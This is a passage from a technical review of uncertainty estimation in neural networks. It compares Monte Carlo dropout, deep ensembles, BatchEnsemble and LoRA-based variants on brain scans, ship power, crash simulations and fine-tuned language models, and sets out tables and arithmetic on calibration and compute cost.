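In the Camelyon17 experiment, each tile gets one label. A segmentation network labels every point in a scan, so its uncertainty can also show where it may be wrong. Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Shifts 2.0* on three-dimensional brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, in which the network marks the damaged tissue. They had only 33 scans for training, from four locations in France and the Netherlands. The shifted scans came from Ljubljana in Slovenia and Lausanne in Switzerland, where the scanners and the people who marked the damage were different.

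The study evaluates uncertainty estimates with an error-retention curve. It replaces predictions with the true answers, starting with the most uncertain prediction, and tracks the average error that remains. Suppose four predictions have squared errors of 9, 4, 1 and 0. If larger errors have higher uncertainty, the average falls from 3.5 to 1.25, 0.25 and then 0. If the ranking is reversed, the average stays at 3.5 after the first replacement, then falls to 3.25 and 2.25. The area under the curve is smaller if the model makes smaller errors or ranks them better.

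The main networks were U-Nets, a convolutional design for segmentation. Dropout was run with a rate of 0.5 and five passes, and ensembles had five members. The study also tested UNETR, which replaces part of the U-Net with a transformer. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true damage, where higher is better, and the area under the retention curve, where lower is better.

| Model | Overlap, familiar (%) | Overlap, Lausanne (%) | Retention area, familiar (%) | Retention area, Lausanne (%) |
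|---|---|---|---|---|
| One U-Net | 67.6 | 55.8 | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| U-Net with MC dropout | 61.8 | 50.1 | 2.52 | 7.89 |
| Five U-Nets | 68.9 | 57.5 | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| One UNETR | 69.3 | 56.8 | 1.95 | 6.47 |
| Five UNETRs | 71.4 | 59.5 | 0.63 | 2.88 |

Dropout marked the damage in the Lausanne scans less accurately than a single U-Net but still had a smaller retention area. Its uncertainty must therefore have been better at locating errors, by enough to offset its lower accuracy. Its retention area was close to the ensemble's in Lausanne but not in Ljubljana, where it was 6.77 compared with the ensemble's 4.66. Dropout might be useful to a doctor who checks the most uncertain places, but one who relies on the unchecked output would be better off with a single U-Net.

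A single UNETR beat an ensemble of five U-Nets on retention area at Lausanne, so changing the architecture helped more than training extra networks. The comparison between single and multiple predictions is slightly uneven because it ranks errors by entropy for single networks but by a form of mutual information for dropout and ensembles. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the dropout networks may have been too small for such a high dropout rate, or that the added noise kept them from training well.

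A team can also combine the methods by training several dropout networks. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* reports that a 2019 study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, by Filos and colleagues found such combinations more accurate than a plain deep ensemble. In the WILDS tests, adding dropout to an ensemble made only a small difference. It lowered ECE from 0.019 to 0.014 on the wildlife photographs and raised it from 0.071 to 0.081 on the cells. The combination also loses dropout's main advantage of needing only one training run.

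### Random passes in object detectors

An object detector has to find objects in a picture as well as name them. Dropout is a poor fit for the convolutional layers in many detectors, because neighbouring positions carry similar information and switching off one leaves the others to supply it. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, compared it with two alternatives that also need only one trained network. DropBlock switches off whole patches of a layer's output. Stochastic depth skips entire blocks of a residual network:

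$$x_{l+1} = x_l + b_l\,F_l(x_l)$$

Here $F_l$ is the computation in block $l$, and $b_l$ is randomly 0 or 1. If $b_l$ is 0, the input passes through unchanged, so each pass uses a shallower version of the network.

Müller and colleagues tested the three methods on detectors including YOLO and RT-DETR, using the photographs of COCO and a shifted counterpart called COCO-O. They report that stochastic depth detected objects about as well as dropout, with slightly better calibration and error ranking. Their Bayesian derivation has the same gap as the one for dropout, an ill-defined KL term, which they replace with weight decay. The benchmark compares ways of drawing random passes but includes no deep ensemble, so it doesn't show whether one network is enough.

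### Household wealth and ship engines

When a model predicts a number, a shift can make its prediction intervals too narrow. In one WILDS task, models estimate the wealth of an area in Africa from a satellite image, and the test images come from countries outside the training data. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* compared nominal and observed coverage at ten confidence levels and averaged the gaps. On the new countries, the average gap was 0.382 for a single network, 0.316 for ten dropout passes and 0.283 for an ensemble of five. The 95% confidence intervals for the dropout and ensemble gaps overlap, so neither method was clearly better.

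All the predicted intervals were much too narrow, mainly because the team fixed the standard deviation of the noise at 0.1 for every model, whichever method it used. They chose that value because a single network arrives at it when it learns the noise during training. The typical error was about 0.5 for both methods on the new countries, and about 0.4 even on familiar ones. The noise estimate reflected how closely the networks fit their training images, and the disagreement between dropout passes or ensemble members was too small to make up the difference.

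Shifts 2.0 includes a second task, predicting a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, its load and the weather. The data are measurements taken every minute over four years. Malinin and colleagues separated familiar from shifted data by wind speed and date. Wind speed stands in for sea conditions that the sensors do not record, and the date captures changes such as marine growth on the hull. Each ensemble had ten networks, and each network predicted a mean and a noise variance for every input.

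A single network's typical error rose from 1,296 kW on familiar data to 1,985 kW on shifted data. The table gives the area under the error-retention curve, in units of 100,000 kW². The first column combines familiar and shifted measurements from the real ship.

| Model | Real ship | Simulated range of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 10.97 | 5.27 |
| MC dropout | 10.00 | 5.39 |
| Ensemble of ten | 9.52 | 4.20 |
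| Ensemble of ten dropout networks | 9.28 | 4.97 |

On the real ship, dropout achieved about two thirds of the ensemble's improvement with a tenth of the training runs. A network that used variational inference, which also trains only once, scored 9.57 and practically matched the ensemble.

The last column tests combinations of conditions that real ships seldom meet, such as high speed in severe weather, so the researchers used a physics model to calculate the power. On these data, dropout was slightly worse than a single network, while the ensemble was clearly better. The ensemble's average squared error was only 8% lower than the single network's, but its retention area was 20% lower, so it must also have ranked its errors better.

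A symbolic model from DeepSea, a shipping technology company, had a smaller typical error than the ensemble (1,213 kW versus 1,427 kW), but the ensemble had a smaller retention area (4.20 versus 4.55). If a person or another system can take over the uncertain cases, the model that makes larger errors but flags them better may be more useful.

### A crash simulation in which the ensemble failed

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, reached the opposite conclusion about ensembles. Chavare trained networks to predict how a car's steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier. Such networks replace slow simulations, so engineers can try many designs. Chavare varied the thickness of two parts of the beam and ran 90 simulations, using 85 for training and 5 for testing.

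The dropout network learned its dropout rates during training, and each prediction used 50 passes. The ensemble had ten members. For each method, Chavare drew a band of two standard deviations on either side of the average prediction. He then checked how often the band contained the simulated movement of one point on the beam, over 101 moments in each crash. A calibrated Gaussian band would contain about 95% of the values. Dropout's band contained all of them, and the ensemble's contained 42%.

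| Test run | Dropout coverage (%) | Dropout band width (mm) | Ensemble coverage (%) | Ensemble band width (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 14.5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 37 | 100 | 14.3 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 33 | 100 | 14.1 | 67 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 12.6 | 67 | 11.1 |
| 83 | 100 | 15.3 | 65 | 10.0 |

The test runs came from the same sampling plan as the training runs, so the result describes calibration on familiar designs rather than under deliberate distribution shift. Three test thicknesses lie slightly outside the range Chavare gives for the design, but the training runs probably extend just as far.

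The ensemble members also did not predict a variance, so Chavare's band came only from the disagreement between their predictions. This leaves out an essential part of the method by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whose own test without a learned variance also gave intervals that were far too narrow, so one would expect low coverage here.

A learned variance would probably have helped. The simulation has no measurement noise, but a variance output can also learn the size of a network's errors. Nine of the ten members had errors of about 2.2% to 2.3% on the training runs and 2.5% on the test runs, so a variance fitted to the training runs should have been roughly the right size for the test runs.

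An ensemble with a noise term can even have intervals that are too wide. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* tested networks that learned a noise level on the Boston Housing data. On average, the ensemble's intervals contained the true value about 10 percentage points too often, and dropout's about 3 points too rarely. When the test data came from a range of values missing from the training data, the ensemble's coverage was 4.5 points too high and dropout's was almost exactly right. The crash result therefore doesn't show that ensembles in general are overconfident in regression.

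Dropout's band didn't include a noise variance either, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The dropout passes varied more, which reduced accuracy. The dropout network's average error was 4.5%, almost twice that of a typical ensemble member. On other problems, intervals based only on the spread of dropout passes have been too narrow, so full coverage on five similar crashes is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

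Coverage also does not show whether a method's intervals widen when its predictions are worse, which matters for flagging doubtful ones. Both methods made larger errors on runs 33, 5 and 83 than on runs 16 and 37. The ensemble's band was about three to four times as wide on the harder runs, while dropout's average width was about the same on both groups. An engineer would therefore have learned more from the ensemble about which designs to simulate again, though dropout was the better choice for a reliable interval.

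Even that advantage was partly accidental, because one of the ten members trained badly and had a test error of 6.7%. If nine members agree and the tenth differs by 9 mm, the standard deviation is 2.7 mm and the band is almost 11 mm wide, close to the widths on the harder runs. Without that member, the ensemble's bands might have been narrow on all five designs. Chavare attributes the very low coverage on runs 16 and 37 to an error that the nine well-trained members shared.

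### Results across the shifts

Dropout clearly beat the ensemble in two cases, both where the ensemble members had learned nearly the same function. A team can often detect this similarity before any shift occurs. On Amazon reviews by familiar reviewers, average confidence was 0.727 for a single network and 0.722 for the ensemble, so the extra networks were already adding very little. The ensemble won by wide margins on the image tasks, where training produced members that differed.

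In the table, higher values are better for AUARC, and lower values are better for ECE, coverage gap and retention area. A tie means the difference is small compared with the reported uncertainty.

| Data and shift | Passes / members | Measure | MC dropout | Ensemble | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, new locations | 10 / 5 | ECE | 0.138 | 0.019 | Ensemble |
| Satellite images, different years | 10 / 5 | ECE | 0.349 | 0.128 | Ensemble |
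| Cell images, new batches | 10 / 5 | ECE | 0.288 | 0.071 | Ensemble |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 10 / 5 | ECE | 0.020 | 0.058 | Dropout |
| Online comments, all groups | 10 / 4 | ECE | 0.007 | 0.010 | Tie |
| Online comments, worst group | 10 / 4 | ECE | 0.417 | 0.349 | Ensemble |
| Pathology slides, other scanners | 10 / 5 | AUARC | 0.951 | 0.958 | Tie |
| Brain scans, Lausanne | 5 / 5 | Retention area (%) | 7.89 | 7.40 | Ensemble, narrowly |
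| Brain scans, Ljubljana | 5 / 5 | Retention area (%) | 6.77 | 4.66 | Ensemble |
| Household wealth, new countries | 10 / 5 | Coverage gap | 0.316 | 0.283 | Tie |
| Ship power, real data | – / 10 | Retention area (100,000 kW²) | 10.00 | 9.52 | Ensemble, narrowly |
| Ship power, simulated conditions | – / 10 | Retention area (100,000 kW²) | 5.39 | 4.20 | Ensemble |
| Crash simulation, no deliberate shift | 50 / 10 | Coverage, about 95% intended | 100% | 42% | Dropout |

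## Dropout settings, number of passes and cost

Results for MC dropout vary between studies partly because researchers use the name for many different procedures. One team may switch off 5% of the units before the final layer, while another may switch off half the units in every layer. A deep ensemble avoids these choices but takes more compute to train and more space to store.

### Rate and placement

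With fixed weights, the variance between passes is proportional to $r/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the dropout rate. Raising $r$ from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore multiplies the variance by nine and the standard deviation by three. But training at the higher rate also changes the weights, and too high a rate lowers accuracy.

The same dropout rate disturbs a deep network more than a shallow one. At a rate of 0.1, a chain of units with one unit per layer has a 0.73 probability of losing no units in a pass if three layers have dropout, and 0.12 if twenty do. Residual networks reduce this effect because each block's input also bypasses the block. A rate copied from another architecture may therefore produce much more or much less disagreement between passes than it did there.

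Ovadia and colleagues placed dropout before every convolutional and dense layer of their CIFAR-10 network, but not on the input pixels. In their MNIST network, they put it only before the fully connected layers. Zamyatin and colleagues put it inside each residual block, after the first convolution. Of the two teams, only Ovadia and colleagues compared placements within one network, testing full against last-layer dropout in their 2019 benchmark.

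Dropout's uncertainty estimates also depend on the activation function. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) tests each method with its best activation function and settings on a noisy sine curve. Dropout did best with a rate of 0.15 and SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but disagreement between passes still rose outside the training data only in one central peak. With other activation functions, it did not rise outside the training data at all. Ensembles worked with several activation functions and gave stable results with about ten members.

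### Batch normalisation and dropout added after training

Batch normalisation layers rescale activations by a mean and variance stored during training, and dropout changes that variance. If an activation has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and dropout divides the surviving values by $1-r$, the mean stays the same but the variance becomes

$$\frac{v + r\mu^2}{1-r}$$

With $\mu = v = 1$, the variance is 1.22 at a rate of 0.1 and 3 at a rate of 0.5. *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem this causes with conventional dropout, where the normalisation layers store the larger variance during training but receive activations with the smaller one when dropout is turned off for prediction.

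MC dropout keeps the masks on at test time, so it avoids this mismatch if the network was also trained with dropout. Adding dropout to a network trained without it creates the opposite mismatch. A normalisation layer that stored a variance of 1 now receives inputs with a variance of 1.22 or 3, so the standard deviation of its outputs is 11% or 73% too large.

Switching a whole network back to training mode is an easy way to turn dropout on, but it also makes batch normalisation use the statistics of the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Switching only the dropout layers avoids this.

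Adding dropout after training is still common, and Klein lists it as one of the method's practical advantages. The evidence on how much it harms the uncertainty estimates is indirect. Ovadia and colleagues trained with dropout, and at the upper quartile of corruption on CIFAR-10, dropout achieved 64% of the ensemble's reduction in expected calibration error (ECE). Zamyatin and colleagues added dropout after training, and it achieved 62% of the ensemble's reduction at the strongest corruption level.

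The similarity suggests that training with dropout may matter less than the Bayesian derivation implies, but the experiments also differed in the number of passes, the number of ensemble members and the size of the networks. The usual CIFAR-10 version of the 20-layer network has about 0.27 million parameters, while the 18-layer network in the rerun had 11.17 million. A direct test would train the same network with and without dropout, then apply the same dropout masks to both.

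### Learning the rate

Searching for good dropout rates by trial means testing every combination, which takes 625 training runs for five possible rates in each of four layers. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) instead learn the rates by gradient descent along with the weights.

An ordinary mask is either 0 or 1, so a small change in the rate usually leaves it unchanged and gives no useful gradient. Concrete Dropout replaces this choice with a smooth approximation. For each unit, the computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

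$$d = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{r}{1-r} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

It then multiplies the unit's output by $1-d$. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a small $t$, such as 0.1, pushes most values close to 0 or 1. At a rate of 0.1, drawing $u = 0.5$ gives a $d$ of almost exactly 0, so the unit stays on. Drawing $u = 0.95$ gives 0.999, which practically switches it off. $d$ crosses 0.5 at $u = 0.9$, so about 10% of units drop out, which matches the rate. Because $d$ varies smoothly with $r$, training can adjust the rate.

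The training objective also needs an extra term. Random masks usually make the training data harder to fit, so minimising the misfit alone would tend to drive the rate to zero. The KL divergence in the Bayesian derivation contains a counterweight that is constant, and therefore irrelevant, when the rate is fixed. For a layer with $K$ input units and $N$ training examples, it adds

$$-\frac{K}{N}H(r), \qquad H(r) = -r\ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

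to the average loss per example. $H(r)$ is largest at a rate of 0.5, so this term favours more randomness. With 1,000 units and 1,000 examples, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.269. With 100,000 examples it lowers the loss by only 0.0027, so the misfit dominates and the learned rate tends to fall.

Concrete Dropout therefore answers part of Osband's objection that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. It learns a separate dropout rate for each layer in one training run, but a layer's rate is the same for every input. Learning the rates can't remove the limit on uncertainty between clusters in a network with one hidden layer, and it did not widen the bands for the harder runs in Chavare's crash simulations.

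### Choosing settings without shifted data

Engineers usually have to choose the dropout rate on clean held-out data, as Ovadia and colleagues did, but this data may favour a lower rate than shifted data would. A good score on familiar inputs can also hide a serious failure, as it did for the transformer that Jaeger and colleagues tested on tissue slides.

If the training data come from several hospitals, cameras or years, an engineer can withhold one of them, use it to choose the dropout rate, and then retrain on all the data. If the data have no such groups, the engineer can use artificially corrupted data to choose the rate. In both cases, a rate that suits the simulated shift may not suit the real one.

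An ensemble also has training settings, such as the learning rate, that someone has to tune on familiar data. But adding members trained in the same way never worsens the expected Brier score on clean or shifted data, whereas raising the dropout rate can.

### How many passes or members

The same property explains why gains flatten quickly. Let $V$ be the variance of the predicted probabilities across an unlimited number of passes, added over the classes. The expected Brier score after averaging $T$ independent passes is

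$$\mathrm{Brier}_T = \mathrm{Brier}_\infty + \frac{V}{T}$$

Five passes therefore give 80% of the possible improvement over a single pass, ten give 90% and fifty give 98%. The formula also holds for ensemble members, but with different values of $V$ and $\mathrm{Brier}_\infty$. Adding dropout passes cannot improve the expected score beyond dropout's own $\mathrm{Brier}_\infty$, which may be worse than an ensemble's.

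Ovadia and colleagues saw this flattening on blurred CIFAR-10 images, where the Brier score improved little beyond about five passes. Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but the first five gave most of the gain. The formula is exact only for the Brier score, but it also closely fits the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the 2017 ImageNet ensembles. It predicts that five networks achieve 89% of the improvement that ten do, and the measured figure was 88%.

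Measuring disagreement on a single input takes more passes than measuring the average prediction. If the predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, their variance estimated from $T$ passes has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$, which is 71% for five passes, 47% for ten and 20% for 50. Ranking inputs by disagreement is therefore a reason to run 50 passes, even if five are enough for the averaged probabilities. A five-member ensemble has the same sampling problem, though its members' disagreement may differ more between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

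More dropout passes or ensemble members do not help when all the predictions are wrong in the same way. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, trained small ReLU classifiers on artificial data with two input variables. The two classes typically lay at different distances from the origin, and the data became sparse beyond a distance of about 20 or 30. At distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000, both dropout and ensembles gave uncertainty close to zero. Neither the number of passes (50, 200 or 500) nor the number of members (5 to 50) made a significant difference. This is expected from the theorem of Hein and colleagues if all the networks extrapolate towards the same class.

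### Training, storage and prediction

Ovadia and colleagues compared the computing and storage needs of their methods. For $k$ passes or members, the main costs are:

| Method | Training runs | Networks stored | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | One full pass |
| Temperature scaling | 1, then one number to fit | 1 | One full pass |
| MC dropout | 1 | 1 | $k$ full passes |
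| Last-layer dropout | 1 | 1 | One full pass and $k-1$ runs of the last layer |
| Deep ensemble | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ full passes |

At equal $k$, dropout and an ensemble need the same computation for each prediction. In practice, engineers often use many passes and few members. Suppose a network has 25 million parameters and uses four bytes for each:

| | Dropout, 50 passes | Dropout, 5 passes | Ensemble of 5 |
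|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Parameters stored | 25 million | 25 million | 125 million |
| Storage | 100 MB | 100 MB | 500 MB |
| Full passes per prediction | 50 | 5 | 5 |

With 50 passes, dropout saves four training runs and 400 MB compared with the ensemble but needs ten times as much computation for each prediction. If one pass takes 4 milliseconds and the passes run one after another, a prediction takes 200 milliseconds with dropout and 20 with the ensemble.

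Dropout takes less compute to train, but a deep ensemble can take less in total if it makes enough predictions. Suppose training goes through a million images 90 times, and training on an image takes about as much compute as three forward passes. One run then takes the equivalent of 270 million passes, so training one dropout model instead of five ensemble members saves 1.08 billion. If dropout uses 50 passes per prediction and the ensemble uses five, the ensemble takes less compute in total after 24 million predictions. If dropout also uses only five passes, the ensemble always takes more.

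The comparison also assumes that the engineer already knows a suitable dropout rate. A team that trains five networks to compare five rates uses as much compute as it would to train an ensemble of five, and then discards four of the networks.

Measured costs roughly follow this arithmetic. On one graphics processor, Zamyatin and colleagues needed 15 minutes for a single network, 18 for dropout and 75 for an ensemble of four, including evaluation. The ensemble took five times as long as the single network rather than the expected four, and they don't explain why. Klein measured prediction time on small ARM processors, the type used in phones and embedded devices. On one of them, a batch of 128 digit images took 8.2 milliseconds with one convolutional network and 81.7 with ten.

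### Dropout in the last layer only

Last-layer dropout removes nearly all the extra computation, because the earlier layers run only once. A typical 50-layer residual network for ImageNet uses about 4 billion multiplications per image, and its last layer uses only about 2 million. Fifty last-layer passes therefore add about 2.5% to the computation for one ordinary prediction, compared with 4,900% for fifty full passes.

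On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, last-layer dropout had a slightly worse median ECE than the plain network, and more samples did not help. It also lacked the benefit of full dropout on the unknown newsgroups and the Amazon reviews.

A likely reason is that the last layer receives the same features in every pass. If blur gives an image of a cat the features of a dog, dropping a few at random still leaves mostly dog features. Masks in earlier layers can change which features the network computes.

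Last-layer dropout lost less of full dropout's benefit on the other two large datasets of Ovadia and colleagues. On ImageNet, it achieved about half of full dropout's reduction in median ECE. Its median NLL was also better, at 2.86 compared with 3.05 for full dropout and 2.91 for the plain network. On the shifted advertising data, the medians were 0.79 for the plain network, 0.60 for last-layer dropout, 0.58 for full dropout and 0.55 for the ensemble, so last-layer dropout achieved almost 90% of full dropout's improvement. Last-layer dropout is therefore worth testing when prediction time is limited, but full dropout's results don't necessarily apply to it.

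Another way to save computation is to share the early layers and train several separate last layers, or heads. Klein tested a version he had helped develop, in which a penalty pushes the heads towards different predictions on unlabelled images from outside the training data. Ten heads on the digit classifier took 7.9 milliseconds, about the same as one network.

On a digit dataset with many ambiguous images, the heads had an ECE of 1.0%, compared with 5.0% for an ensemble of five. They detected unknown images with an AUROC of 99.4%, against the ensemble's 99.0%. Variation in the last layer can be useful if the training is designed to create it. But the method needs suitable outside images and careful tuning, and these figures do not measure its performance under gradual corruption.

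### How many networks dropout is worth

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, proposed a more intuitive scale for such comparisons, the deep ensemble equivalent. This is the smallest number of independently trained networks whose ensemble matches the method's score. The score is NLL after temperature scaling, so improvements that could be had by fitting a single temperature don't count. They interpolate between ensemble sizes, so the equivalent need not be a whole number.

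They found that many elaborate methods performed only as well as an ensemble of a few independently trained networks, even with many samples. Methods that sample around one solution, including dropout, generally did worse than those that collect several solutions during training. They tested on data similar to the training data, so the ranking does not show how well dropout works under shift.

The figures from Zamyatin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the ensemble size that matches dropout, both on clean images and under the strongest corruption. They give ensemble NLL only for one network and for four, but the ImageNet results suggest that NLL falls approximately as $a + b/M$ for $M$ members. On clean CIFAR-10 images, NLL is 0.237 for one network and 0.152 for four, so $a = 0.124$ and $b = 0.113$. Dropout's NLL of 0.210 then corresponds to an ensemble of 1.3 networks. The same calculation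 for the strongest corruption gives 1.7.

These values come from four passes without temperature scaling, in a network trained without dropout, so they may not apply to a well-tuned network. They still show that averaging several passes can be much less useful than averaging the same number of separately trained networks.

### Networks that share weights

Several designs try to obtain more variety than dropout without the storage costs of an ensemble. BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, gives all members one shared weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $i$ has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, which rescale the rows and columns:

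$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

The circle means multiplying matching entries. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Four BatchEnsemble members add 4,096 numbers to these, while four separate networks need over a million weights for the same layer.

The savings in computation are smaller. All members can run together in one batch, but each still needs its own multiplication by $W$. The members can split each training batch, but each then sees only part of the data in a given round. Zamyatin and colleagues instead showed every example to every member, and training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the full ensemble.

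Masksembles, from Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), replaces dropout's fresh random masks with a small fixed set. Each mask defines an ensemble member, and the designer controls how much the masks overlap. Identical masks give a single network, while masks with no units in common give separate smaller networks.

Packed ensembles, from Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), place several narrow networks side by side inside one larger network. For example, a convolutional layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3×3 filters has 589,824 weights. Splitting the channels into four independent groups reduces this to 147,456. Doubling the total width brings it back to 589,824 and gives four members, each half as wide as the original. The members share no weights in such layers, so they can learn different solutions, but each has less capacity than a full network.

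A team can also run several dropout passes through each member of an ensemble. With $M$ members and $T$ passes each, this takes $M$ training runs and $MT$ passes per prediction. Let $B$ be the variance between networks and $W_d$ the average variance between passes of one network. The average prediction's expected Brier score then exceeds its limit by

$$\frac{B}{M} + \frac{W_d}{MT}$$

Extra passes reduce only the second term. If $B$ is 0.10 and $W_d$ is 0.05, five networks have an excess of 0.030 with one pass each and 0.021 with ten passes each. Ten networks with one pass each have an excess of 0.015. Compared with five networks making ten passes each, they need a fifth of the computation per prediction but twice the training.

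### Two studies of BatchEnsemble

In January 2026, two studies reached opposite conclusions about BatchEnsemble. Zamyatin and colleagues reported that it behaved almost like a single network, both in their CIFAR-10 rerun and in small, fully connected networks trained on MNIST. In the MNIST test, the four BatchEnsemble members gave nearly identical answers on familiar digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing, while the members of a deep ensemble often disagreed.

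Their theoretical explanation is that BatchEnsemble can reach very few of the weight combinations that separate networks can. If one member has the weights 1 and 2 in one row and 3 and 4 in the next, another can double the whole first row but cannot double only the 1. This can't be the full explanation, because a dropout mask also only rescales whole columns of a shared matrix, yet dropout's passes disagreed far more than BatchEnsemble's members. The difference may come from training, since dropout imposes random masks while BatchEnsemble learns its scalings and can make them all equivalent.

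*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) found the method competitive with deep ensembles on five tabular datasets and two time series. For the tabular data, the networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, the ensembles had ten members, and the dropout rate was 0.1. To create shift, the researchers chose two influential input variables and removed cases with the lowest and highest 2.5% of values for each from the training data. These cases went into the test set and made up roughly half of it.

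The clearest shift was in a dataset of Californian house prices, with values rescaled to between 0 and 1:

| Method | Typical error, familiar | Typical error, shifted | Disagreement (variance), familiar | Disagreement (variance), shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | about 0.10 | about 0.54 | 0.013 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | about 0.10 | about 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | about 0.10 | about 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.386 |

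BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble's error and came close to its NLL, although its members disagreed only about a fifth as much under shift. More disagreement was not clearly better here, since the deep ensemble's total variance was 0.417, about 13 times its average squared error, and its intervals were probably much too wide. Dropout's total variance of 0.226 was closer to its squared error of about 0.29, but only because its predictions had become poor.

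Under shift, BatchEnsemble was also the best method for predicting income from census data, and it tied with the deep ensemble for best on speech sounds. It had the lowest NLL on both time series. The comparison with dropout is less certain, because Blørstad and colleagues used a single dropout rate and small networks.

Zamyatin and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks make it hard for BatchEnsemble members to differ because they reuse the same weights across an image. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the MNIST result, where the network had no convolutions. They attribute their disagreement with the original BatchEnsemble paper mainly to scale, since Wen and colleagues trained larger networks for longer. But scale can't explain why BatchEnsemble worked in the tiny networks used for tabular data.

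The share of parameters that belong to individual members may partly explain this, since members with more parameters of their own can differ more from each other. Ten members added 65% to the parameters of the census network and 148% to those of the speech-sound network. Four members added only 0.4% to those of the 18-layer image network and about 8% to those of the small MNIST network. Neither study tested this explanation.

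An experiment by Blørstad and colleagues is consistent with this. They applied BatchEnsemble to only the last layers of a ten-layer network, and the results were significantly worse when it covered fewer than eight layers. As with last-layer dropout, restricting the variation to the end of the network saved resources but lost much of the benefit.

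## Dropout and ensembles in fine-tuned language models

Few teams can afford to train several large language models from scratch, so the members of an ensemble usually share one pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a task. Developers also pretrain many of these models without dropout, so a team that wants to use Monte Carlo dropout has to add dropout during fine-tuning.

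### Where the variation comes from

Most comparisons use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction to it, called an adapter, as the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0 a + BAa$$

Here $a$ is the layer's input and $h$ is its output. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter contains 65,536.

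LoRA dropout usually switches off part of the adapter's input and leaves $W_0a$ unchanged, so the passes can differ only through the adapter's correction. If the correction to one output is $s$, spread evenly over 4,096 inputs, and the dropout rate is 0.1, the variance formula for a linear layer gives a standard deviation of $s/192$, or about 0.5% of $s$. Real corrections are less even and many layers contribute, but passes will still differ little wherever fine-tuning changed little.

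An ensemble trains several adapters on the same frozen model. Training normally starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so every member begins as the pretrained model. In the earlier linear example, suppose the pretrained weights are (1.9, 0) and the target at (1, 0) is 2. A member with $A = (1, a_2)$ then needs a $B$ of about 0.1, and it predicts $2 + 0.3a_2$ at (1, 3). If $a_2$ has a standard deviation of 1, the members' spread there is 0.3, compared with 3 for members that started from separate random weights. The adapters' predictions on unfamiliar inputs therefore differ less when the pretrained model needs less change to fit the task, even if its predictions on those inputs are wrong.

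Adapters also reduce dropout's advantage over ensembles in storage and training time. A rank-8 adapter for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 4.47 million trainable parameters, according to *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Ten such adapters add less than 1% to the model's storage. A typical training run takes 5 to 20 minutes, according to *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for fine-tuned models.

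*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that an ensemble of three takes about three times the training time and peak memory of ordinary fine-tuning, although the memory figure would not apply if the members were trained one after another. It reports four times the training time for dropout, which is surprising because dropout only adds a mask to each training step.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

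The standard test for these methods began with Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six question sets, including school science, missing words in sentences, and true-or-false questions about a passage. They used the model's probabilities for the possible answers, such as A, B, C and D, as class probabilities, and compared ten passes with a dropout rate of 0.1 to ensembles of three adapters.

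Dropout barely helped on questions like those used for training. Averaged over the six sets, the ECE was 19.8% for a single adapter, 18.8% for dropout and 15.2% for the ensemble. Accuracy differed by at most about three points on any set.

To measure the effect of shift, they tested models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, on other questions. The ARC sets represent a small shift because they also contain school science questions. Specialist subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, represent a larger one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, also used Llama 2 7B with three adapters, while Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives some results from the three papers.

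| Model and test questions | ECE (%), single | ECE (%), dropout | ECE (%), ensemble | NLL, single | NLL, dropout | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Yang), OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 (Yang), ARC-Challenge | 22.2 | 21.4 | 18.5 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
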